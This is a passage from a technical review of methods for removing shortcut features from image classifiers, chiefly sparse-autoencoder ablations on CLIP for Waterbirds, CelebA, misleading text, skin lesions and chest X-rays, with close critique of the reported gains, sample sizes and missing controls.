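Joseph and colleagues zeroed features in one layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 at a time. They chose the selection threshold by one of two rules. Under the strict rule, they sought the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the relaxed rule, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and allowed the other groups to lose up to 4% in accuracy.

Yalavarthi and colleagues edited the final embedding with SAEs trained on a general collection of captioned images. They chose their settings without labels, by searching for edits that made an image equally similar to two descriptions of the cue, such as "male" and "female".

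On CelebA, Joseph and colleagues classified gender, with blond hair as the shortcut, while Yalavarthi and colleagues classified hair colour, with gender as the shortcut.

| Dataset and method | Backbone | Worst group, before → after | Overall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, zeroing, strict | ViT-B/32 | 22.4% → 24.6% | 68.8% → 69.0% |
| Waterbirds, zeroing, relaxed | ViT-B/32 | 22.4% → 36.6% | 68.8% → 70.1% |
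| Waterbirds, DIAL | ViT-B/32 | 41.4% → 52.8% | 68.5% → 71.9% |
| Waterbirds, DIAL+ | ViT-B/32 | 41.4% → 42.3% | 68.5% → 68.5% |
| Waterbirds, DIAL | ViT-L/14 | 31.9% → 68.7% | 83.7% → 82.6% |
| CelebA, zeroing, strict | ViT-B/32 | 77.8% → 81.1% | 92.8% → 93.6% |
| CelebA, zeroing, relaxed | ViT-B/32 | 77.8% → 86.7% | 92.8% → 94.7% |
| CelebA, DIAL | ViT-B/32 | 78.9% → 83.5% | 84.3% → 85.5% |
| CelebA, DIAL | ViT-L/14 | 73.4% → 85.2% | 81.2% → 86.9% |

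The strict gains are small in absolute terms. On Waterbirds, the worst group is waterbirds on land, with 642 test images, and 14 more of them came out right. On CelebA it was six more out of 180. These are also the best results over 12 layers and several SAEs, so luck may account for some of the gain. The CelebA result is more convincing because the best SAE improved the worst group in all 12 layers. On Waterbirds, only five layers improved under the strict rule, all with L1 SAEs. The top-k SAEs and the SAEs trained on Waterbirds itself didn't improve the worst group in any layer. (The main table in the paper pairs 24.6% with an overall accuracy of 71.95%, but that second figure belongs to a different SAE, which lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.)

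A gain in the worst group can hide losses in the others. Under the relaxed rule, 91 more waterbirds on land were classified correctly, while the other three groups together had only about 18 fewer correct images. With DIAL on ViT-L/14, the worst group had at least 236 more correct images, but average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. If that average counts every test image equally, the other groups had about 300 fewer correct images or more. Adding a constant to the "waterbird" score would also get more waterbirds right and more landbirds wrong, without an SAE, so it would be a useful comparison.

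DIAL+ has to find the shortcut without being given its name. On ViT-L/14 it reached 69.2% on Waterbirds, slightly better than DIAL, and on CelebA it came within 0.1 points of DIAL on both backbones. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, DIAL+ brought almost no improvement, while DIAL gained 11 points. Both methods find suspect images the same way, so DIAL+ probably picked the wrong features, perhaps because its count misses a background spread over many features.

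Much of DIAL's large gain on ViT-L/14 depends on which images it edits. When Yalavarthi and colleagues applied the projection to every image, worst-group accuracy reached only 51.6%, compared with 69.2% when they edited only the suspect ones. On ViT-B/32 the difference was 2.5 points. They attribute the difference to harm done to images that were fine before. But the model has probably misclassified the suspect images, and with only two classes, almost any edit that changes a wrong prediction corrects it. Projecting out an equally large random subspace from the same images would show how much of the gain comes from changing predictions that were probably wrong, whatever features are removed.

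### Written text

Zeroing worked better against misleading text. Joseph and colleagues compared photographs from 100 ImageNet classes with and without an added word, and selected the features in CLIP's last layer whose mean activation rose by more than 1 when the word was added. They then added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a selected feature. This makes zeroing a little more like projection, because it includes related features that the activation comparison missed. The final set had 495 of the 49,152 features, and zeroing them lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

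They compared this with Defense-Prefix, which learns an extra token to put before the class name in the text prompt and leaves the image encoder alone. These are the accuracies on three published collections of images with misleading text:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
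| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

On its own, the SAE beats Defense-Prefix on only one of the three collections, by one point. Combining the two methods helps most on the third collection, probably because Defense-Prefix changes the text side of CLIP and the SAE changes the image side.

The gains on written text, 4 to 25 points, are much more consistent than those on Waterbirds. Text is a local cue that looks similar across images, and the paired photographs isolate it well. The features also carried over from artificial text to collections made by other people. But a classifier that needs to read labels or signs would presumably lose more than 0.7 points if these features were removed.

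### Fine-tuned networks with few labels

Ahsan and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and simpler convolutional network, on Waterbirds and trained an SAE on the last vector before the output layer. They then set the 1% of features most correlated with the cue to zero and passed the resulting reconstruction to the unchanged output layer.

They compared this with two methods that use the same group labels and no SAE. *Last-layer retraining* (Deep Feature Reweighting) keeps the backbone and refits only the output layer on data with balanced groups. *Group subsampling* trains the classifier on equally many images from each group. These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over three seeds:

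| Network and method | 25 labels per group | 200 labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no correction | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| ResNet-50, SAE | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-50, last-layer retraining | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| ResNet-50, group subsampling | 59.0% | 76.2% |
| AlexNet, no correction | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| AlexNet, SAE | 41.2% | 50.3% |
| AlexNet, last-layer retraining | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| AlexNet, group subsampling | 53.1% | 72.1% |

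On ResNet-50, the SAE does best when labels are scarce. It needs labels only to rank the features, and 25 per group seem to be enough for that. Using 50 labelled images from only two of the four groups gave 81.8%. With 200 labels per group, last-layer retraining does about as well as the SAE. The SAE's five-point lead at 25 labels per group is uncertain, because each test group has only 100 images and the standard error of each group's accuracy is about four points.

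On AlexNet, the SAE more than doubles worst-group accuracy but stays far below group subsampling. Last-layer retraining also stalls at 56% to 58%, however many labels it uses. AlexNet's last vector may contain too little information about the bird once the network has learned to rely on the background. If so, removing the background features can't restore that information, and no method that leaves the backbone unchanged can do well.

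### Why the gains differ so much

Zeroing a feature can only affect images where it is active. In the gender task, the worst group is presumably blond men, so the blond-hair features are active in the images the classifier gets wrong. The same is true of written text. But Joseph and colleagues define the Waterbirds cue as a water background, and their worst group is waterbirds on land. A feature that responds only to water is already zero in those images, so removing it can't help. If they applied the definition as written, this could explain much of the weak result. DIAL removes features for both land and water.

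The backbone also matters. Yalavarthi and colleagues ran DIAL on five, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Backbone | Waterbirds, before → after | CelebA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 31.9% → 68.7% | 73.4% → 85.2% |
| EVA02-E/14 | 37.9% → 56.7% | 80.5% → 86.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 41.4% → 52.8% | 78.9% → 83.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | 51.1% → 63.9% | 80.0% → 81.6% |
| SigLIP | 61.4% → 66.2% | 79.1% → 82.0% |

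On Waterbirds, backbones that started lower tended to gain more. ViT-L/14 gained 37 points, and the other four gained between 5 and 19.

The choice of SAE matters much more for Waterbirds than for CelebA. On ViT-L/14, DIAL reached 68.7% on Waterbirds with a Matryoshka SAE, 56.0% with JumpReLU and 41.5% with BatchTopK. On CelebA, all three reached between 84% and 85%. An SAE trained only on the roughly 4,600 Waterbirds training images reached 49.3%, and average accuracy fell from 83.7% to 75.2%. An SAE trained only on about 140,000 CelebA images did almost as well on CelebA as the general one. Backgrounds probably take more features to represent, so a poor SAE is more likely to miss part of the cue.

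The effect of the layer is harder to assess. Joseph and colleagues got their best Waterbirds results in the third layer with their strict rule and in the sixth with their relaxed rule, and their best CelebA results in the eighth to tenth. This fits their idea that a diffuse cue is easier to separate in early layers. But the strict rule gained nothing on Waterbirds in the last two layers, while DIAL gained a lot by editing the final embedding. So editing late layers can help with backgrounds, at least with a different way of selecting and removing features.

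The rule for choosing the threshold can matter as much as any of this. Using the same scores, Joseph and colleagues got 24.6% on Waterbirds with one rule and 36.6% with the other. Both rules need validation images with group labels, which researchers could also use for last-layer retraining. DIAL's search needs no labels, although the ranges it searches differ by dataset and backbone.

### Missing controls

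The previous section listed comparisons that an ablation needs. The studies report few of them:

| Experiment | Random features | Reconstruction with nothing removed | Neurons chosen the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues, Waterbirds and CelebA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Joseph and colleagues, written text | No | No | No |
| Yalavarthi and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Ahsan and colleagues | No | No | No |

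When Joseph and colleagues removed random features, worst-group accuracy was between 22.1% and 22.6% on Waterbirds and between 77.2% and 78.9% on CelebA. This is a weak control if most of the random features were inactive. But it suggests that reconstruction error didn't cause the gains, because overall and worst-group accuracy both stayed exactly at the baseline in most layers. That would be unlikely if an imperfect reconstruction had replaced the activations.

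Removing neurons on CelebA raised worst-group accuracy to 80.6% at best, under the relaxed rule, compared with 86.7% for SAE features. On Waterbirds, removing neurons gave the same result as the baseline in every layer under both rules. The search may have removed no neurons there, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of how well neuron removal works.

A reconstruction-only control matters more for DIAL. Yalavarthi and colleagues' formula for the final edit starts from the reconstruction, but their pseudocode for choosing the settings starts from the original embedding. With the BatchTopK SAE, which had a high reconstruction loss, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by almost 12 points. Some of that drop may come from the reconstruction rather than from removing the background, and the reconstruction could also explain part of the gains elsewhere.

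Ahsan and colleagues also give the classifier a reconstruction, so part of their 15-point gain on ResNet-50 could come from the SAE failing to reproduce some background information. They don't specify which background counts as the cue, either. If the cue is water and the worst group is again waterbirds on land, it is unclear why removing water features should help that group.

They also varied the percentage of features they removed. Accuracy rose sharply at first, then stayed level until they had removed more than 70%. They see this plateau as a sign that the SAE reliably separates shortcut and object, and as a practical advantage because the percentage doesn't need tuning. But the plateau would also appear if most features were inactive or barely affected the output. And if the ranking runs from most positive to most negative correlation, features for the opposite background come last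 and are still in place at 70%. The sharp rise is better evidence that the top-ranked features matter, provided the curve starts from the plain reconstruction. Removing the same percentages of features at random would make the curve much easier to interpret.

### Methods that need no sparse autoencoder

CLIP's final embedding is approximately a sum of contributions from the parts of its layers. The most useful parts are the *attention heads*, which run in parallel in each layer and pass information between tokens. An alternative to removing features is to find the heads that contribute background information and replace each head's output with its average over the dataset.

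Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) tested the effect of removing location information from six vision transformers in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. They mapped each component's contribution into CLIP's embedding space and scored it against words for locations, such as "sea", "forest" and "marsh". They then replaced the ten components most closely tied to location, but not to the type of bird, with their average values. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 50.7% to 74.4% for CLIP, from 80.0% to 91.1% for DINO (DINOv2's predecessor), and from 96.7% to 97.8% for DINOv2. Average accuracy rose for all six models, so the worst-group gains didn't simply come from losing accuracy on other groups.

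In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked at birds on the "wrong" background and picked the heads that mattered more when CLIP misclassified the bird than when it got the bird right. They averaged these heads out, then strengthened the heads that represent the bird, along directions from a language model's list of differences between waterbirds and landbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 73.3% on ViT-B/16 and from 44.5% to 74.6% on ViT-L/14. Applying the same steps to random heads worked poorly. These figures overstate what removal alone achieves, because averaging out heads was not enough by itself and the strengthening step contributed more.

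The method requires class and background labels, but predicted background labels worked about as well on ViT-L/14 (75.5%) and less well on ViT-B/16 (61.8%). Yeo and colleagues also found that averaging out the selected heads barely affected CLIP's ability to recognise the background. They conclude that these heads link the background to the type of bird, while other heads represent the background itself. If so, it may be possible to remove the link without removing the background information, which would help when the background is legitimately useful for another purpose.

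Simple changes to the text prompts can also be competitive. Yalavarthi and colleagues compared DIAL with Ideal Words, which averages each class's text prompts over the possible backgrounds. On Waterbirds, Ideal Words did better than DIAL on ViT-B/32 (60.3% vs. 52.8%) but worse on ViT-L/14 (64.2% vs. 68.7%). TIE, which was given a background label for every image, reached 78.8% on ViT-L/14. On CelebA, DIAL did better than Ideal Words on both backbones.

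SpLiCE keeps the idea of a sparse dictionary but uses words instead of learned features. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases from image captions and embedded them with CLIP's text encoder. They then approximated each image's embedding with a sparse, nonnegative combination of these vectors. Usually 5 to 20 words have a weight above zero, and they don't need to be interpreted as learned features do.

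The words made the Waterbirds shortcut easy to find. "Bamboo" had the highest weight in the landbird training images, averaging 0.0196, compared with 0.0007 in the waterbird images. In the validation images, where the backgrounds are balanced, its weights for the two classes were almost equal. When Bhalla and colleagues removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and phrases containing "forest" from a linear classifier, accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 60%, and accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 97%. They don't report accuracy for the two groups on water, so the worst-group accuracy after the edit is unknown.

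In a CelebA test of how precisely SpLiCE can remove a cue, removing "glasses" and "eyewear" lowered zero-shot accuracy at recognising glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97% to 96%. SpLiCE's reconstructions of the embedding kept most of the zero-shot accuracy, but they were often no closer to the original than those from a dictionary of random vectors. Its word dictionary also can't represent a cue that has no short name, so an SAE has the advantage for cues that nobody would think to put into words.

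A study of fine-tuning also raises doubts about how much the SAE itself contributes. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with a penalty for activating previously inactive SAE features. Average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet was 64.6%, compared with 64.5% for both a plain penalty on any change to the embedding and a penalty based on principal components. The SAE did better on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, with an F1 score (which balances missed animals against false detections) of 38.1 compared with 34.7. However, the result varied by 1.6 between runs. The study didn't include Waterbirds, so it doesn't show whether simple penalties would also match SAEs at removing a known shortcut.

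### Why baselines from different papers don't line up

It is tempting to put all these results into one ranking. But even before any correction, zero-shot CLIP has very different worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Study | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | 22.4% | | |
| Yalavarthi and colleagues | 41.4% | | 31.9% |
| Yeo and colleagues | | 49.7% | 44.5% |
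| Balasubramanian and colleagues | | 50.7% | |

The two worst-group results for ViT-B/32 come from different groups. The test set has 642 images in each waterbird group and 2,255 in each landbird group. The 22.43% reported by Joseph and colleagues is 144 of 642, so their worst group is a waterbird group and their classifier favours "landbird". The 41.37% reported by Yalavarthi and colleagues fits 933 of 2,255, and no whole number of images out of 642 gives that figure, so their worst group is a landbird group and their classifier favours "waterbird".

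Different prompts could cause this, because rewording one class description moves the boundary between the classes. Different training data could also cause it, because "ViT-L/14" names only an architecture, which OpenAI and others have trained on different image collections. Yalavarthi and colleagues used OpenAI's version of ViT-B/32 but a version of ViT-L/14 trained on a public web collection.

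The test images also differ. Balasubramanian and colleagues rebuilt Waterbirds without background photographs that already contained a bird. Those photographs can make the label wrong if, for example, a duck is swimming behind a pasted woodpecker, so their version is cleaner and probably easier. Ahsan and colleagues tested fine-tuned networks on 100 images per group, which changes the average accuracy because landbirds no longer outnumber waterbirds. For CelebA, Yeo and colleagues found no significant gender bias in zero-shot CLIP and left the dataset out. Yalavarthi and colleagues, however, measured a gap of 5 to 8 points between average and worst-group accuracy.

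These choices also change the results of a single correction method. Yalavarthi and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues both tested Orth-Cali and RoboShot on ViT-L/14. Orth-Cali projects biased directions out of the text embeddings, while RoboShot uses a language model to decide what to project out of the image embeddings. Orth-Cali reached 58.6% in one paper and 73.3% in the other, and RoboShot reached 45.2% and 70.5%. These differences of 15 to 25 points are larger than most of the gains in this section. DIAL's 68.7% and the 74.6% from editing attention heads therefore don't show which approach is better. A fair comparison would need to run both with the same network weights, prompts and test images.

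## Medical images: skin lesions, chest X-rays and scanner marks

In a hospital archive, the images that expose a shortcut are often the rarest, such as a melanoma photographed beside a coloured bandage. Researchers can't create more of them the way they could for Waterbirds, by pasting any bird onto any background. The test groups are therefore small, and the reported gains range from more than 40 percentage points to what appears to be one more correctly classified X-ray.

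### Red tones in melanoma photographs

Dreyer and colleagues found features for red and pink tones in a melanoma classifier. The classifier is a logistic regression on frozen embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin images. They trained the classifier on 3,629 melanomas and 4,000 other lesions from the public ISIC 2019 collection. Their SAE has 30,000 features, at most 64 of which are active per image. The two colour features, which count against melanoma, contributed 4.9% and 2.8% of the classifier's output on average.

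To check whether the classifier uses redness, they doubled the red value of every pixel in the test photographs, with a cap at the maximum, and measured accuracy again:

| | Original | Red doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Other lesions | 68.1% | 82.8% |
| Mean of the two | 74.3% | 71.4% |

The share of melanomas that the classifier misses rises from 19.5% to 40.1%. Every standard error is below 2.4 points, so chance can't explain the change. The mean of the accuracies on melanomas and on other lesions falls by only three points, because the extra red makes the classifier predict "not melanoma" more often, which is correct for the other lesions. Someone who looked only at the mean could easily overlook the problem.

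The recolouring also changes the lesion, often more than the skin around it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the red value of a dark brown pixel in the lesion might go from 0.3 to 0.6, while a pale skin pixel at 0.8 can only rise to 1.0. Dark pigment is real evidence of melanoma, so some of the lost accuracy may come from making the lesion lighter. Recolouring only the skin outside the lesion would separate this effect from the effect of changing the skin colour.

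To correct the classifier, they first needed a direction for redness. They took non-melanoma images only and compared those where one of the red features was above 2.5 with those where it was below 1.0 (its mean is 1.17). The difference between the two average embeddings is the direction $u$. They then retrained the classifier on shifted embeddings

$$x'=x+\alpha\,(p-0.5)\,u,$$

where $p$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, each embedding moves by up to a quarter of $u$ in either direction. The shift is unrelated to the diagnosis, so for a classifier with weights $w$ it only adds noise to the score, with variance

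$$\frac{\alpha^2}{12}\,\langle w,u\rangle^2 .$$

Training reduces this noise by making $\langle w,u\rangle$ smaller, so the classifier depends less on redness. When the researchers doubled the red values again, melanoma accuracy fell by 5.1 points (standard error 2.0) instead of 20.6 (standard error 2.1). A larger $\alpha$ made the classifier even more stable.

This correction uses the SAE's redness feature only to sort the images into red and less red ones, and doesn't use the feature's direction. A few lines of code could do the same sorting from the pixel values. The feature was mainly useful for identifying redness as something worth checking.

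### Coloured bandages beside skin lesions

ISIC also contains a better-known shortcut, which is that coloured bandages appear mostly in photographs of benign lesions. In the version that Ahsan and colleagues used, 50% of the benign lesions and 0.5% of the malignant ones have a bandage. The worst group is malignant lesions with a bandage, where a classifier that relies on the shortcut calls a cancer benign.

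They followed the same procedure as on Waterbirds, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Network and method | 25 labels per group | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no correction | 33.5% | 33.5% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| ResNet-50, SAE | 74.9% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| ResNet-50, last-layer retraining | 20.6% | 30.3% | 58.4% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-50, group subsampling | 27.7% | 38.4% | 61.6% | 58.1% |
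| AlexNet, no correction | 38.6% | 38.6% | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| AlexNet, SAE | 52.8% | 54.1% | 56.5% | 58.9% |
| AlexNet, last-layer retraining | 47.0% | 52.2% | 58.4% | 66.1% |
| AlexNet, group subsampling | 45.2% | 53.1% | 59.7% | 66.5% |

The 41-point gain on ResNet-50 is the largest in the medical studies covered here. Accuracy on the other groups doesn't seem to have fallen. Average accuracy over the four groups rose from 71.6% to 83.0%, so if malignant lesions with a bandage are still the worst group, the other three gained a little over one point on average.

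This shortcut also suits the method because a bandage is a distinct object with a strong colour and, unlike the water in Waterbirds, is visible in the images that the classifier gets wrong.

The labels are also easy to collect. Ahsan and colleagues still reached 74.3% using only benign lesions, 25 with a bandage and 25 without. A researcher could therefore find the bandage features without any examples of the rare and dangerous combination, although measuring the improvement still requires them.

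With 25 labels per group, both retraining methods made ResNet-50 worse than no correction. With 200, last-layer retraining came within two points of the SAE. The standard error is again about four points, so we can't say which is better. On AlexNet, retraining beat the SAE with 100 or more labels per group.

The SAE's scores on ResNet-50 hardly depend on the number of labels. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that a few features clearly represent the bandage, so that even a small sample ranks them first. But the scores would also stay level if the SAE failed to reconstruct the bandage. As on Waterbirds, there is no reconstruction-only control to rule this out.

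Yalavarthi and colleagues tested DIAL on ISIC with BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images, and an SAE trained on images from the biomedical literature. DIAL raised worst-group accuracy from 42.2% to 68.4%, and DIAL+, which isn't given information about the patches, reached 65.5%. All three types of SAE they tried with DIAL improved on the untreated model, with worst-group accuracies between 58.7% and 68.4%.

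These numbers measure a different failure from the one Ahsan and colleagues measured. The usual zero-shot version of ISIC has three groups instead of four because it contains no examples of the dangerous combination, a malignant lesion with a coloured patch.

The edit was also small. DIAL selected the features that make up 10% of the total score and removed only 20% of the component along their directions. Average accuracy rose by half a point, so the other groups must have lost almost as many correct images as the worst group gained. As on Waterbirds, a small shift of the boundary between the two classes could have the same effect.

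### The COVID-19 result

Yalavarthi and colleagues also tested DIAL on a COVID-19 collection of chest X-rays. The task is to recognise pneumonia, and they follow a protocol that groups the images by both diagnosis and the patient's sex. Worst-group accuracy rose from 44.83% to 48.28%, while average accuracy fell from 61.81% to 61.11%.

The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but the percentages narrow them down. If the worst group has 29 X-rays, 44.83% is 13 correct and 48.28% is 14. The worst-group results with two other types of SAE, 20.69% and 34.48%, also fit, as 6 and 10 correct out of 29. The averages fit 89 and 88 correct out of 144. So the gain is probably one X-ray, and the other groups together lost two. (A group of 58 would also fit, and the gain would then be two X-rays.)

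With 29 images, the standard error is about nine points, so a gain of 3.4 points is no evidence that DIAL helped. The other SAEs led to larger losses. Compared with no correction, the worst group had seven fewer correctly classified X-rays with the BatchTopK SAE and three fewer with the JumpReLU SAE. Without correction, the model is right only 62% of the time overall. It may have learned so little about pneumonia that removing a shortcut leaves it with little else to use.

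### A language model searches for the chest drain

Fel and colleagues used a language model to identify which features are shortcuts. Their task was to recognise a collapsed lung in images from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The known shortcut is the chest drain. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues measured an AUROC on CheXpert of 0.85 when all the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain and 0.77 when none did.

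Fel and colleagues made the shortcut as strong as possible by training on 1,152 patients, half with both a collapsed lung and a drain and half with neither. They froze the backbone, a vision transformer for chest X-rays called RAD-DINO, and trained a linear classifier on the average of its output tokens, a vector of 768 numbers.

They trained a top-k SAE on the output tokens, with 12,288 features and k = 64. They then selected the 120 features whose highest activation in each image best separated the two classes. For each feature, they gave the language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the five training X-rays with the strongest activation and highlighted the active patches. The model wrote a short description and a score from 0 to 10. They gave it no drain labels or statistics about the feature.

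The researchers tried two sets of instructions. In the first, they told the model that in the training data, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain, and asked whether each feature marks a tube, drain, catheter or line. They kept the 24 features that scored at least 8. In the second, they didn't mention drains and asked whether each feature marks something that could accompany a collapsed lung but isn't evidence of one. This produced 38 features, including 18 of the 24.

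With the second set of instructions, the model described one feature as a drain running diagonally across the chest. Other high-scoring features marked ECG leads near the shoulders, the top border of the image with printed text such as "portable" or "upright", and the edge of a black strip at the bottom.

The second set of instructions made the search less open by listing medical devices, image borders, printed text and acquisition cues as examples. The features that the researchers show all fall into these categories. The list suits X-rays in general, so the model found the drain without a specific hint, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would recognise a kind of shortcut that wasn't on the list.

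### From features to a retrained classifier

Fel and colleagues used the selected features to sort images, as Dreyer and colleagues did, instead of setting the features to zero. They took the directions from the backbone's own embeddings, so it doesn't matter if the SAE leaves part of the drain in its reconstruction error or spreads the drain over two dozen features.

For the sorting, they used 600 further X-rays, 150 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain. They put the selected features on a common scale and scored each image by their average strength. Within each diagnosis, they kept the 120 images with the highest scores and the 120 with the lowest, and dropped the 60 in between. They then paired high-scoring images with low-scoring ones, which gave 240 pairs. The first direction is the average difference within the pairs, and the others are the main ways the pairs deviate from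 that average. Eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains differ in side, position and course.

They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for using these directions. If $v_1,\dots,v_r$ are the directions and $w$ the classifier's weights, the simplest form of the penalty is

$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^{r}\langle w,v_i\rangle^2 ,$$

where $\beta$ sets its strength. A large $\beta$ pushes the weights towards a right angle with all the directions. For a linear classifier, this has the same effect as projecting the directions out of every embedding before training.

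The features chosen by the language model did capture the drain direction calculated from the drain labels. Projecting this direction onto the space spanned by the eight directions keeps 98% of its length for both sets of instructions. Eight random directions in 768 dimensions would keep about 10%.

Fel and colleagues still used the drain labels to balance the 600 images and to choose the settings by worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients. The balancing matters because every patient with a collapsed lung in the confounded training data has a drain, so sorting images within a diagnosis could not separate those with a drain from those without one. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut would have neither the balanced images nor the validation groups.

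### What 25 patients per group can show

Without correction, worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. Training the same kind of classifier on balanced data gave 56.0%. Fel and colleagues report that several of their penalties matched or exceeded that accuracy when the directions came from the language model's features.

The test set has 100 patients, 25 in each group, so one patient is worth four percentage points. If a classifier gets 56% of 25 patients right, the standard error is

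$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56\times 0.44}{25}}\approx 0.099,$$

or about ten points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 73%.

These numbers leave even the benefit of balanced training uncertain. In the worst group, balanced training classifies 14 of 25 patients correctly, compared with about 8 without correction. If the group is the same in both cases, the gain could come from six predictions changing from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. Chance alone would produce a result at least this one-sided about 3% of the time. If eight predictions changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, the probability would be 11%.

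Claiming to beat balanced training requires a further lead on top of the 14 patients. A lead of two patients would be eight percentage points, but luck would produce it at least half the time. Even if no patient got worse, the lead would have to be six patients, which means an accuracy of 80%. Averaging the scores over three training runs doesn't help much because all the runs use the same 100 patients. When several penalties and two sets of features are compared with the reference, some will probably beat it by luck.

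The data therefore support the weaker claim that the correction works about as well as balanced training. The extra directions also make the comparison with the drain labels harder to interpret, because the main result for the labels uses a single direction. Fel and colleagues note that eight directions also beat one when the pairs come from the drain labels. So if the language model's directions do better than the single labelled direction, it may be because there are more of them.

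Worst-group accuracy is also biased downward in small samples, because it is the lowest of several noisy numbers. If a classifier's true accuracy were 70% in each of four groups, and each group had 25 patients, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 60%. Reporting all four accuracies as counts would make this bias visible.

The medical results differ widely in how far they rise above this noise:

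| Comparison | Images in worst group | Value of one image | Standard error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahsan and colleagues, bandages, ResNet-50 | 100 | 1.0 point | 4.3 points | 41.4 points |
| Fel and colleagues, balanced training against no correction | 25 | 4.0 points | 9.9 points | 22.7 points |
| Yalavarthi and colleagues, COVID-19 | Probably 29 | 3.4 points | 9.3 points | 3.4 points |

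A study would need roughly 240 patients per group to reliably detect a true lead of eight points, assuming that the two classifiers disagree on a fifth of the patients. CheXpert has enough patients, but someone would have to label the chest drains in its X-rays.

Drains are hard to label well. For their 2022 study, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students without medical training mark them, and discarded images on which the two couldn't agree. Fel and colleagues used labels from an automatic detector. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) used their own detector, which had an AUROC of only 0.84 on 60 test images, and kept only the images on which it was most confident.

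Wrong drain labels put patients into the wrong group. Suppose a classifier that looks only at the drain is tested on 25 patients who have a collapsed lung and are labeled as having no drain. It should get all of them wrong, but if three do have a drain, it gets those three right and scores 12%. Its reliance on the shortcut then looks weaker than it is.

The low ceiling of 56% accuracy is a separate problem. That is close to guessing on a yes-or-no question, since coin flips would get at least 14 of 25 patients right about a third of the time. The penalty is probably not the cause, because the same family of penalties brought worst-group accuracy above 95% on a perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds with a frozen DINOv2 and a linear classifier. A collapsed lung can appear as a faint line at the edge of the chest, and averaging all the tokens may dilute it. More training data would probably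 help too. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained whole networks on CheXpert, the AUROC rose from 0.74 with 4,000 images to 0.81 with 24,000.

### Correcting for the drain without a sparse autoencoder

Kina and Petersen used a much simpler method for the same shortcut. A classifier trained normally learns that a collapsed lung is common among patients with a drain and rare among the rest, so it gives patients with a drain higher scores. Kina and Petersen adjusted the two groups' scores separately, as if a collapsed lung were equally common in both.

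As an invented example, suppose 75% of the patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without. Adjusting both groups to 50% divides the odds by three for patients with a drain and multiplies them by three for the others:

| Patient | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Drain, healthy lung | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| No drain, collapsed lung | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The original scores put the healthy patient first, and the adjusted scores put the sick one first.

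In their CheXpert data, 75% of the training patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. They tested an ordinary DenseNet, a convolutional network, on the two groups that contradict this shortcut, sick patients without a drain and healthy patients with one. The AUROC was 0.23, so the network usually ranked the healthy patients above the sick ones. The adjustment raised the AUROC to 0.73. In the two groups that fit the shortcut, the AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73 because the drain no longer helped the network.

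The test set again has only 100 images, with 50 used for each AUROC. The standard error at 0.73 is about 0.07, so the rise from 0.23 is far too large to be due to chance.

This result is encouraging for methods that leave the backbone unchanged, because it means that the network still represented the disease after learning the shortcut. The adjustment is also a strong baseline, with a combined score of 0.73 against 0.56 for last-layer retraining in the same comparison. But it requires knowing at test time whether each patient has a drain. A classifier doesn't require this information if it is retrained to ignore the drain or uses embeddings with the drain features removed.

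### Scanner and hospital marks

Marks from the scanner, such as the word "portable" on the border of an X-ray, can become shortcuts. Staff use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray room, so the word is a clue to how ill the patient is but not a sign of lung disease. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues mention similar preliminary results for mammograms, where the shortcut is the text that names the view. Those results don't involve an SAE.

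Fel and colleagues found features for such text, but they didn't test the text's effect separately. Their penalty covers all the selected features together, and their test groups differ only in the diagnosis and the presence of a drain, so the groups couldn't show any benefit if the classifier also stopped relying on the text. The two sets of instructions led to similar accuracy, although only the second was meant to include text, borders and ECG leads.

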